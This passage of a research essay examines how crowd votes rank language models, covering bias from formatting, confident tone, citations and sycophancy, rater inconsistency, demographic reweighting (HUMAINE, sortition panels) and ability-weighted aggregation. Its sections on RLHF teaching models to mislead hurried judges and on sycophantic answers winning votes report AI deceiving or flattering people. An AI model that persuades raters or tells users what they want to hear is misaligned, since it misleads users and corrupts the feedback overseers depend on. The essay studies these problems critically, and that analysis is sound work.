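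| Capability test | Models compared | Unadjusted ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation slightly on all seven tests, but each drop could be due to chance. The tests also share many models, so their results aren't independent. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 3.1, which had the most striking changes on the live leaderboard, were missing from the comparison with the Epoch index, so those changes remain unchecked.

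A likely reason for the lack of improvement is that better models also format more. The correlation between a model's average use of formatting and its unadjusted rating was 0.60. If good structure is part of what makes those models better, adjusting for formatting also removes some of the real difference in quality from the ratings. The same applies to length, since a longer answer may be more complete. Agreement with a mathematics test is also an imperfect standard for a site whose visitors mostly ask about other things. An adjusted ranking could better identify which models write useful recipes without agreeing more closely with FrontierMath results.

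Formatting helps some readers. A recipe is easier to cook from when its ingredients are listed than when they are scattered through a paragraph. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, highlighting and similar signals helped people remember and apply what they had read. But bold type makes a dose of medicine easier to find whether or not the dose is correct.

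Formatting may influence votes less when people have more to judge by. Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning in conversations with a single question, but only 3.1% higher odds in longer ones. Perhaps people who have seen a model handle a follow-up question rely less on appearances. But visitors chose whether to continue, so those who did may have had different questions or habits.

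Settling this requires changing an answer's format but not its content. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came close in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then asked people and reward models to choose between the versions. Reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and disagreed with the majority of human judges on only about 15% of pairs, which implies that people chose the list in at least about three quarters of pairs. So layout alone can win votes, at least on short questions like those in the experiment.

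These people may still have been right, since a list may have been the better way to answer. Goedecke, a software blogger, argues that someone comparing two replies for the sake of it may fall for polish, while someone trying to fix a program will favour whichever model fixes it. A site could test whether formatting helps by giving people real tasks with each version and measuring how well they do. If the formatted version wins votes but doesn't help anyone finish the task, the preference for formatting is a bias.

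A representative sample probably wouldn't remove the preference for long answers and bold text. Longer answers also did better on Search Arena, a part of Arena for models that can search the web, whose 11,650 users from 136 countries are a very different crowd from compar:IA's mostly French-speaking visitors. Young or technical users might like these features more than most people do, but the wider public probably isn't indifferent to them. If the public shares the preference, it is a correct result for a developer that wants to know what people like. It becomes a shared error only when voters choose a well-presented answer over a more accurate one and the developer treats the result as a measure of accuracy.

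Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side. This is sensible because the difference shows how much a model's position depends on presentation, though it can't show which position is correct.

### Confident mistakes

Tone is easier to judge than formatting, because a confident tone doesn't make a false statement any more useful. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Paid raters then marked the errors in each answer. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

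The raters missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in the assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers counted fewer. The cautious answers were shorter, which left less room for mistakes. Carelessness doesn't explain the raters' mistakes well, because raters in the project's main quality check spotted planted mismatched answers over 97% of the time. However, the researchers' count is not a fully neutral standard, because they knew what they were looking for.

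Factual errors had little effect on overall ratings, even when raters could see them. Hosking and colleagues asked separate groups to rate the quality of answers and to mark their faults. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters can notice a refusal in a second, whereas checking a claim can take several minutes, and they can give an overall rating without doing it.

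These models are now old, but newer evidence suggests that tone still affects people. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged an AI partner's contributions to a shared task. When the researchers added expressions of doubt to exactly the contributions that were wrong, acceptance of them fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct ones barely changed. People can therefore make good use of doubt when it is attached to the errors.

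Expressions of uncertainty appear in the right places much less often when the AI has to decide for itself where to put them. In another version of the experiment, the AI flagged 42 contributions as uncertain, and 29 of them were wrong. Acceptance of the errors it didn't flag rose from 56% to 62%. That rise may be due to chance, but we'd expect it if people take the absence of doubt as reassurance.

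A voter who prefers the more confident of two answers from current models is relying on a real but weak sign of correctness. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of the wrong answers in a test of several models contained no expression of doubt. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. Training on voters' preference for confident answers rewards models for sounding confident whether or not they are right, which makes confidence an even weaker sign.

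Citations can mislead in the same way. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes and used a language model to check whether the web pages cited in some 800 conversations supported the claims attached to them. Voters favoured answers with more supporting citations (a Bradley–Terry coefficient of 0.285), and favoured answers with more irrelevant citations almost as strongly (0.273). They seem to have rewarded citations without opening the sources. These are correlations, and a model that cites a lot may be better in other ways, but it's hard to see why irrelevant citations would do nearly as well as supporting ones if people were reading them.

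All of these would probably pass the test for a shared error. People of every background have limited time, and few check a plausible claim. A representative sample might contain more or fewer experts than a particular rater pool, but most of its members would still be amateurs on most subjects they judged.

### Training on people who can't check

If raters can't tell a correct answer from a persuasive one, training on their ratings might produce models that persuade better without being right more often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one experiment, they used a reward model built from Arena votes to train a small model that answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. Human judges then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right.

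Training raised the judges' approval rate for the model's answers by 9.4 percentage points but hardly improved the model's accuracy. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that the judges accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In a similar experiment with computer programs, approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little gain in correctness.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* became a standard reference for the danger of training on human approval, but its experiments had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that training had cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model did not receive the story at all, so it could reward an argument for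 sounding good but could not check whether it was true.

When they fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three experiments, without the human judges, and changed several things at once. With the new model but the old, shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story accounts for much of the improvement.

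The original claim holds only in a narrower form. The judges did accept more wrong answers, so a model that has learned to argue can persuade people in a hurry to accept mistakes. But the experiments don't show that ordinary training produces such a model when the model has the information it needs to be right. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. The danger is probably greatest on questions where neither the model nor the rater can easily find the answer, because raters can then reward only persuasiveness.

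### Insecure code with high scores

Programming forums provide an example from outside AI that is relevant because AI developers have used forum votes as preference data. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Mengsu Chen, Felix Fischer and colleagues (2019) examined 1,429 Stack Overflow answers containing security-related code and judged 785 secure and 644 insecure. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones.

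Exposure explains only part of this gap. The insecure answers averaged about 36,500 views, against 18,700 for the secure ones, and more readers means more votes. But dividing the average score by the average number of views still gives about 3.8 points per 10,000 views for insecure answers and 2.7 for secure ones.

Insecure code often appears to work. If a program refuses to connect to a website because of a faulty security certificate, code that turns off certificate checks makes the error message disappear. Readers vote for that code because it solves their problem, and the weakness shows only if someone attacks the program. Getting every programmer to vote would add many people who had run the code but few who had tried to break into it. A panel of security specialists would judge the code better, but it would be deliberately unrepresentative of programmers as a whole.

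### How often voters are wrong

It is harder to find out how common such mistakes are in ordinary chatbot feedback. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) looked at what PRISM's 1,500 participants had written when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by friendliness and helpfulness at 23%. The researchers then fact-checked 50 randomly chosen conversations between participants and chatbots, spending up to half an hour on each claim.

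Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings or opinions and contained little to check. Only 12 answers made factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the participant chose the answer with the most mistakes. These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate. Even nine out of 12 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The models also date from 2023.

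The individual cases differ in whether a more representative sample would have helped. Some answers repeated false statistics that also appear in reputable reference works, and almost any voter would have accepted them. One participant, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot until it invented something. Another asked about the safety of COVID-19 vaccines and dismissed the accurate replies as propaganda. If the site attracts unusually many voters who share this belief, a more representative sample could reduce the resulting error in the total.

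Surge AI's 52% disagreement with Arena's voters is much more alarming, but the company sells an alternative to Arena's free votes, and its disagreement doesn't prove the voters were wrong. Besides the cake pans, it describes a vote on *The Wizard of Oz* in which an answer that put one of Dorothy's lines in the wrong scene beat one that placed it correctly.

Two people who choose between two answers at random will disagree half the time, so if all 500 votes had a winner, the 52% disagreement between Surge AI's reviewers and Arena's voters is no better than chance. Yet the voters can't be choosing at random, because they pick the stronger model about two thirds of the time. The reviewers may have applied a very different standard, or the sample may have included many votes for "tie" or "both are bad", which make exact agreement less likely. Without knowing how Surge AI chose the votes and counted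 ties, we can't convert 52% into an error rate.

Other checks found more agreement. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts review 100 votes from Search Arena, and the experts agreed with the voters 68% of the time, leaving out ties. We'd get the same rate if experts and voters each picked the better answer 80% of the time and erred independently. In *SciArena* (2025), a voting site for questions about scientific literature, a review of votes from the scientific community concluded that they were reliable. The people running the sites did both checks, and their interest is the opposite of Surge AI's.

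Surge AI also says that Arena's voters skim for two seconds and click. *RSI Arena* (2026) offers some evidence from a voting site that ran for four days, online and at a conference on language models. Its organisers discarded nearly a quarter of 1,685 votes, partly because some voters hadn't had time to read both answers. But when they planted 102 comparisons in which one answer was off-topic, voters passed 100 of them. Most of these voters were paying some attention, though conference visitors are not typical and an off-topic answer is much easier to spot than a misplaced line from a film.

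LMArena has said its leaderboard is designed to show which models people prefer, so the criticism applies mainly to people who cite the ranking as evidence of accuracy.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a shared error that can survive even when people's opinions are perfectly balanced. Suppose half of a site's visitors support one party and half the other, and each visitor asks about their own party's economic record. One model tells each visitor what they hope to hear, and a second gives everyone the same accurate figures. If 60% of people on each side prefer the answer that agrees with them, the flattering model wins 60% of the votes. It would win 60% with any other mix of parties too, because it fits its answer to each visitor.

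In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues looked for this tendency in the preference data from Anthropic's early raters. They found that agreement with the user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater would choose. People also sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a user's false belief to one that corrected it. However, as Wen and colleagues point out, the model in that part of the research had been told to deceive, so its answers were probably more persuasive than usual.

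Bharadwaj and colleagues later tested flattery more directly. They wrote 100 questions that each expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy, and created a plain and a sycophantic answer to each. Human judges chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, and reward models did so at a similar rate. But commercial language models acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time, so a developer that replaces human raters with AI judges to save money could make sycophancy worse.

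The even split may understate the pull of agreement in real use. The judges were reading someone else's conversation, so the praise wasn't for them, whereas the people who gave GPT-4o a thumbs-up or thumbs-down were the ones being flattered. The rewritten answers were also rather obvious in their flattery, congratulating the user on an "insightful question". Agreement that leaves out inconvenient facts is harder to notice.

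This suggests a fairly easy experiment. A developer could show the same pairs of answers to the users who asked the questions and to strangers with a mix of views. If users choose the agreeable answer much more often than strangers do, then having strangers judge questions of fact would remove part of the error. This would change who judges which conversation without changing the overall make-up of the crowd. Users' own judgement would still decide matters of taste.

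### Answers from people with no opinion

People sometimes record a preference they don't have. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. They had apparently picked an answer rather than admit they had no view.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the same thing happens when people rate AI. One PRISM participant greeted a chatbot with "Hello" on three occasions, got the same polite reply each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart, and judged that 25 of them reflected no real preference. Some of these differences may simply be due to PRISM's participants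 rating several answers on one screen, since a plain greeting could deserve a high score next to bad replies and a low one next to charming ones.

In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. On three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the responses differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 out of 100 for harm, but rated another version with different technical wording 0.

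If such answers were purely random, they would cancel out in a large crowd. But the less consistent half of raters in PluriHarms gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. The paper's abstract describes this gap as the effect of removing inconsistent raters, but removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

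Asking everyone wouldn't solve this problem. A census would give a very precise average, but it would include all the people without a settled view, whose answers would still depend on how the question was worded. Balancing the sample by age or politics wouldn't help much either, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits explained little or none of the variation in how consistent people were.

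Dropping inconsistent raters to reduce error can also change the result by changing who is left in the crowd. Suppose 100 people judge a request and 55 call it safe. Among the 50 less consistent raters, 35 call it safe, and among the 50 more consistent ones, only 20 do. Removing the first group turns a 55% majority for "safe" into a 60% majority for "harmful". This is an improvement if the 35 were guessing, but if most of them sincerely hold a more relaxed view of risk, the developer has removed their view from its data.

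The usual checks wouldn't reveal the change. If consistency has little to do with age, sex or politics, the remaining raters could match the census as well as before and still be much stricter on average.

The measure of consistency may favour strict raters. Someone who rates nearly every request between 90 and 100 can rarely contradict themselves by 15 points, but someone who uses the whole scale easily can. This alone could explain some of the link between inconsistency and leniency. It would be fairer to compare raters who are equally strict on average and check whether the inconsistent ones still judge individual requests differently.

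Developers can also collect better evidence before discarding any raters. They can let raters say they have no opinion, and repeat a few questions in different words to see which answers stay the same. If a rater is consistent about medical advice but not about greetings, it makes more sense to discount their ratings of greetings than to drop the rater. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces a better reward model.

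## Reweighting feedback to match a population

A developer that knows who its voters are can try to correct for an unrepresentative mix. The usual method is post-stratification, in which the developer sorts voters into groups and weights each group by its share of the target population instead of its share of the votes.

### How post-stratification works

Suppose a site collects 1,000 votes on models A and B. Younger people cast 800 of them and choose A 70% of the time. Older people cast the other 200 and choose A 30% of the time. A gets 560 votes from the first group and 60 from the second, or 62% overall. But younger people make up only 40% of the population the site wants to represent. Giving each group its proper share produces a different winner:

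0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%

The site can get the same result by weighting each vote. The weight is the share of the population in the voter's age group divided by that group's share of the votes. This is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, for younger voters and 0.6/0.2, or 3, for older ones, so each older voter counts as much as six younger ones.

This makes the total less precise, because most of the result now depends on 200 people. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the loss:

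effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,000 (800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9), so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,000, or 500. The same calculation gave an effective size of about 31 for the pool of 100 unequally active raters. Here the margin of error grows from about 3 points to about 4, which is worthwhile if the correction removes a 16-point error.

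Post-stratification requires information about each voter, which the public voting sites mostly lack. Termignon and colleagues say that compar:IA may add optional questions about broad user categories and familiarity with AI. The answers would help, but visitors who answer the questions may differ from those who skip them.

### When the correction makes things worse

The calculation treats 200 older voters as representative of all older people. Suppose most of them are retired engineers with unusual tastes, and 60% of the older people who did not vote favour A. If only a tiny fraction of the population voted, true support for A is about 64% (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 60%).

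| Estimate | Share for A | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw votes | 62% | 2 points too low |
| Reweighted votes | 46% | 18 points too low |

The raw total was nearly right because the site had few votes from these unusual older people. Reweighting tripled the weight of those votes and produced the wrong winner.

Reweighting assumes that, within each group, people who voted resemble people who didn't, and here that assumption failed. Nobody can check it from the votes alone, for the same reason that Meng's correlation can't be estimated from clicks. It also failed in practice in the Census Bureau's vaccination survey, which was still far off after weighting for education and race.

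If the site knows that engineers are overrepresented among its older voters, it can split that group by occupation. But smaller groups need more extreme weights. Suppose engineers cast 180 of the 200 older votes but make up a tenth of older people. Each of the other 20 older voters then needs a weight of 27, and the effective sample size falls to about 68. Past some point, recruiting more people from the underrepresented group works better than giving more weight to the few who voted.

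### HUMAINE's ranking

HUMAINE combines both approaches by recruiting people from chosen groups and then reweighting their feedback. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) presented it in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour to compare 28 models. They sought similar numbers from 22 overlapping groups, made up of three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK.

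Participants chose their own topic and wrote at least three messages, each sent to two anonymous models at once. They then picked a winner or declared a tie on each of four qualities and overall. This produced nearly 24,000 overall verdicts.

The ranking formula extends Bradley–Terry in two ways. First, a model's strength depends on who is judging:

strength = θ + (u for age + u for ethnicity + u for politics) / √3

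Here θ is the model's baseline score, and each u measures how much better or worse the model does with the participant's group than with the other groups of that kind. Second, the formula allows for ties. If η is A's strength minus B's, then

P(A wins) = exp(η) / (exp(η) + exp(−η) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (exp(η) + exp(−η) + ν)

A larger ν means more ties. The fit estimates all these numbers together and pulls the group adjustments towards zero unless the votes differ consistently between groups, so a few odd votes can't give a model a large positive adjustment for one group. Finally, Petrova and colleagues average each model's group adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the population, and add the result to θ.

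A hypothetical example shows how much this last step can matter. Suppose a model's adjustment is +0.3 among people aged 18–34, zero among those aged 35–54, and −0.3 among those aged 55 and over. Against an equally strong rival that appeals to all ages alike, the model would win 59% of decisive votes from the youngest group and 41% from the oldest. These three groups are about 29%, 33% and 38% of American adults, so the weighted adjustment is only about −0.015, which lowers the model's overall win rate from 50% to 49%. Weights correct little when a project recruits balanced groups, but they would matter much more on a site where 80% of the voters were young.

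The formula also simplifies by adding the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, so being over 55 has the same effect whatever a person's ethnicity. It can't represent combinations of traits, which Homan and colleagues found mattered in safety ratings. Although the paper describes the weights as census data, neither country's census includes a question about politics, so the weights for politics must come from somewhere else.

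### What HUMAINE found

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models under the statistical model. A DeepSeek model came second, followed by models from Mistral and xAI with similar scores.

Participants' preferences differed most by age. On average, a model's rank in an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Some of each figure is noise, but the groups were roughly similar in size, so noise is unlikely to explain the larger figure for age. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18–34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people over 55, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Older participants also declared ties slightly more often, at 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest.

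On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the verdicts were ties, compared with 10% when participants judged which model won overall. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become similar in this respect, or that ordinary conversations gave participants too little to judge. The second explanation seems likely for chats about sport or cooking. But health was the most common subject, at 13% of conversations, and a participant who can't tell which medical answer is safer might also choose a tie. A high tie rate therefore doesn't show that the models are equally safe.

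The group differences did not greatly change the top of the table. In *HUMAINE*, an account of an earlier release with 27 models, Prolific says they were not large enough to "fundamentally alter the top-level rankings". This fits the arithmetic above, and Gemini's large lead made a change in first place unlikely. Further down, models were so close that small differences could move them several places. The data is public, so anyone could check what the correction did by ranking the models with and without the population weights.

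As in POPQUORN, traits that barely predict one person's judgement can still affect the aggregate result. According to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models up to June 2026, age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation in individual judgements. Yet DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked higher in the UK. Where models have similar scores, a shift of one or two percentage points is enough to change their ranks this much.

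The HUMAINE paper's three authors all work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* promotes the leaderboard together with the company's "diverse, representative pool of verified participants". Prolific therefore benefits when people believe that open voting sites are unrepresentative and that its own pool is the remedy. The first belief has plenty of independent support, but the second needs separate evidence.

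### How representative Prolific's participants are

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares two samples of American adults who answered the same survey in late 2024. The researchers, from the Sentience Institute, recruited 1,510 people from Prolific with its "Representative Sample" option and 1,099 through the polling company Ipsos and similar panels.

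The Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex, and roughly matched it on ethnicity and region. On other traits, the two samples differed considerably:

| Trait or answer | Prolific | Ipsos |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 51% | 39% |
| Did not finish high school | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| Politics, from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative) | 2.83 | 3.14 |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 64% | 29% |
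| Work with AI | 31% | 19% |
| None of the listed experiences with AI | 16% | 48% |
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 57% | 66% |

After weighting, the samples still differed on 82% of the survey's questions by more than chance would explain. With samples this large, even a difference of about 4 percentage points is more than chance would explain, so the differences were widespread but not necessarily large. Weighting reduced precision only slightly. The effective sample size was 1,269 for the 1,510 Prolific participants and 1,023 for the 1,099 Ipsos participants.

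The weights for the Prolific sample covered only age, sex and ethnicity, but adding education, politics and experience with AI might not help much. Pauketat and colleagues estimated how much of the gap in answers came from differences in measured traits, including age, income, politics and exposure to AI. These differences explained about 4% of the gap in moral concern about AI, and adjusting for them would have widened the gap for several other attitudes. People who join Prolific seem to differ from other people of the same age, income and politics in ways that the survey didn't measure, as the older voters did in the worked example.

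The Ipsos sample isn't a perfect standard either, because it also came from people who had joined survey panels. There is no official count to show which sample was closer to the truth, as there was for the vaccination surveys. Ipsos did match the census on more traits, including education.

These findings concern opinions about AI, not choices between two chatbot answers, so they don't prove that HUMAINE's ranking is wrong. HUMAINE adjusts for politics but not for education or experience with AI, and Petrova and colleagues list education among the traits future versions should include. To measure any remaining error, researchers could ask a panel recruited as carefully as the Axios–Ipsos one to judge some of the same saved conversations.

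### Asking the public for rules and preferences

AI companies have also recruited members of the public to help decide how their models should behave. According to Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked a demographically representative sample of 1,000 Americans in 2023 to rank their concerns about AI safety, with OpenAI as the intended audience.

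The same group then worked with Anthropic on a set of rules for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 American adults proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals. The sample matched the country on age, gender, income and region, but not on race, because the recruitment company's tools didn't allow it. The researchers also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because pilot tests without this screen had produced poor data. The screen may have excluded a large minority of adults, since a survey the researchers cite found that only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023.

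Huang and colleagues used a program to divide voters into two groups by similarity of opinion. They scored each rule by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other, rather than by its overall support. If one group is twice as large as the other, a rule that wins 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller has 89% support overall and scores 0.69. A rule that wins 86% of both groups has less support overall but scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second rule would have qualified. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. That is largely true, but requiring considerable support in both groups makes it harder for the larger one to impose its views.

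Anthropic trained one model on the resulting rules and another on the company's own rules. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the publicly guided model showed less social bias. On political questions, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every American political group than the other model's were. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's rules stressed impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion. Training a model on rules the public chose can therefore make its answers less similar to the public's own.

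OpenAI later asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of a series of sensitive questions. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that their choices agreed about 80% of the time with an AI model's reading of the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. OpenAI changed the rules in response to some of the disagreements and set other proposals aside. Participants had to read English, which OpenAI acknowledges is a source of selection bias. In a follow-up called *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the participants' reasons into criteria for scoring answers. They note that the shorter set of criteria, with up to four per question, often reflects the dominant views in the pool.

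*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study by Meta's researchers, showed that the choice of answers can matter as much as the choice of people. Even a perfectly representative sample can't reveal a preference for an answer that participants never see. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people from nationally representative samples in five countries, asking them to choose among answers written or selected to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the 21 models tested mostly produced secular and individualistic answers. When a model wrote four answers in the usual way, between 60% and 80% of the sets contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that put security first.

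Zhang and colleagues found a simple improvement, asking one model to write four answers that reflect different values. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. Of these people, 2,215 belong to groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. The researchers avoid calling these groups representative because the groups, unlike the survey samples, don't match the population on education or region.

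### Choosing raters by lottery

Developers can also apply demographic corrections when they train a model. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) borrowed a method from citizens' assemblies, which pick members of the public by lottery (sortition) with quotas.

The panel came from a pool of 1,394 PRISM raters, with quotas to match American adults on seven traits: age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. Each category's share of the panel had to be within a tenth of its target, so a group that makes up 20% of the population could fill between 18% and 22% of the seats. The largest panel that could meet every quota had 145 members. Many panels of that size qualified, and an algorithm assigned each a probability of being drawn. It set these probabilities to make the least likely rater's chance of selection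 as high as possible, then the next least likely rater's, and so on.

The researchers used this lottery in two ways. For the "Hard Panel", they drew one panel and trained only on its members' choices. For the "Soft Panel", they kept everyone and weighted each rater by their chance of selection, so a rater with a 30% chance counted three times as much as one with a 10% chance. In both methods, a rater's total influence did not depend on how many comparisons they had made. Averaged over many draws, the Hard Panel training objective would equal the Soft Panel one.

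Sana and colleagues then trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) using Direct Preference Optimization. For comparison, they trained copies on all the PRISM data without weights and on PRISM's own representative US sample. They tested the models on 3,000 questions about the 75 rules from Anthropic's public exercise. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and ranked the models' answers.

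| Training data, 8-billion-parameter model | Raters | Pairs of answers | Wins against the model trained on all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 61.8% |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 52.0% |

The model trained on PRISM's US sample (230 raters and 9,541 pairs) ranked between these two. The order was the same at all three model sizes, and the advantage over training on all the data grew with size.

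Most of the difference behind the Hard Panel's 61.8% must come from something other than representativeness, because the Soft Panel aims at the same demographic mix and gained only 2 points. One possible explanation is chance, since the panel was drawn only once. Another is repetition. All the models had the same number of training steps, so the Hard Panel model trained on each of its pairs about 20 times, while the model trained on all the data used each pair twice. The ranking fits this explanation, with the smallest dataset first and the next smallest second. Sana and colleagues retrained the two small-data models with fewer steps and got the same order with slightly smaller gaps, but even then the Hard Panel model trained on each pair about 12 times. Training a model in the same way on a randomly chosen panel of 145 raters would show how much the quotas contributed.

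Even the Soft Panel's small gain has two possible causes, because the method both changed the demographic weights and stopped prolific raters from counting more than others. A comparison that weighted each rater equally, without quotas, could separate the two effects.

The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of the 145 members came from PRISM's US participants, and 27 were from the UK. The method assumes that a married Catholic graduate from Chile can stand in for one from Ohio, although country may affect a person's views more than marital status does. The worked example makes the same assumption about retired engineers.

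### A perfect correction still measures opinion

Reweighting the keen bakers' votes on cake pans to match the public would have made the total less accurate, because even a perfect correction recovers only what the public prefers, which may not be the correct answer.

HUMAINE's data suggests that the difference affects real rankings. In "The State of HUMAINE", Prolific reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, got top marks for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness but finished in the bottom half for preference. People found them careful and clinical, and preferred livelier answers. That may be a good reason to choose another model for a chat about a hobby, but it isn't one for a question about drug interactions.

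The same participants rewarded both useful and sycophantic answers, but they rewarded usefulness more. An AI model scored the conversations, and the researchers adjusted for how strong each chatbot was overall. An answer that did one standard deviation better than its rival at achieving the user's goal had 28% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% win rate to 56%. An answer that was one standard deviation more sycophantic had 12% higher odds, which would raise it to 53%. Better demographic weights would remove the effect of sycophancy only if some groups were largely unaffected by it and the sample had too few of them.

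### Who chooses the population

Reweighting also requires someone to decide whose opinion the total should represent. With the original votes, A wins whenever younger people make up more than half of the target population. A company that wants to please its current users might reasonably choose a young population, and a government department might choose all adults. They would announce different winners from the same 1,000 votes without either making a mistake.

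The choice matters just as much between countries. A combined British and American ranking could count every adult equally, which would give Americans about five times as much influence as Britons, or count the two countries equally. Given the differences Prolific found, some models would probably rank differently under the two methods. A worldwide ranking that counted every person equally would give India and China more than a third of the total weight, although many people in both countries have never used the models on the list.

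Huang and colleagues argue that developers should define the relevant public explicitly, so that nobody mistakes it for everyone. So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen that public themselves. Anthropic chose American adults who already knew something about generative AI, and OpenAI chose people who could read English. The companies also chose the questions and kept the final say over the rules.

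A company has reasons to keep that final say. OpenAI points out that its participants judged examples one at a time, without considering wider effects such as large-scale political persuasion. A representative panel could also vote for a rule that harms a small minority. But a company that picks the population, writes the questions and decides which answers to adopt can't reasonably present the outcome as the public's decision.

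A leaderboard can reweight its votes to match more than one population. Once a site has information about its voters, calculating a second set of weights takes almost no extra work. The site could publish one ranking for its own users, another for all adults and another for each country, with the effective sample size beside each. If the same model leads every ranking, the choice of population doesn't affect which model comes first. Otherwise, readers can use the ranking for the people they care about, provided that enough of those people voted.

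## Aggregation methods that aim at the correct answer

A developer that wants correct answers rather than an accurate measure of public opinion has little reason to count everyone equally. It can give more weight to people who are usually right, favor answers with more support than expected, or require agreement between people who usually disagree. These methods can find the correct answer when the majority is wrong, but each relies on an assumption about how correct answers differ from popular ones.

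### Weighting votes by ability

If a developer knows how often each rater is right, it can calculate how much each vote should count. On a question with two possible answers, a rater who is right with probability p should get the weight

log(p / (1 − p))

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, the natural logarithm of 9 (the odds of being right). One who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so five of them together get 2.03. The more accurate rater therefore outvotes five of the less accurate ones, but not six.

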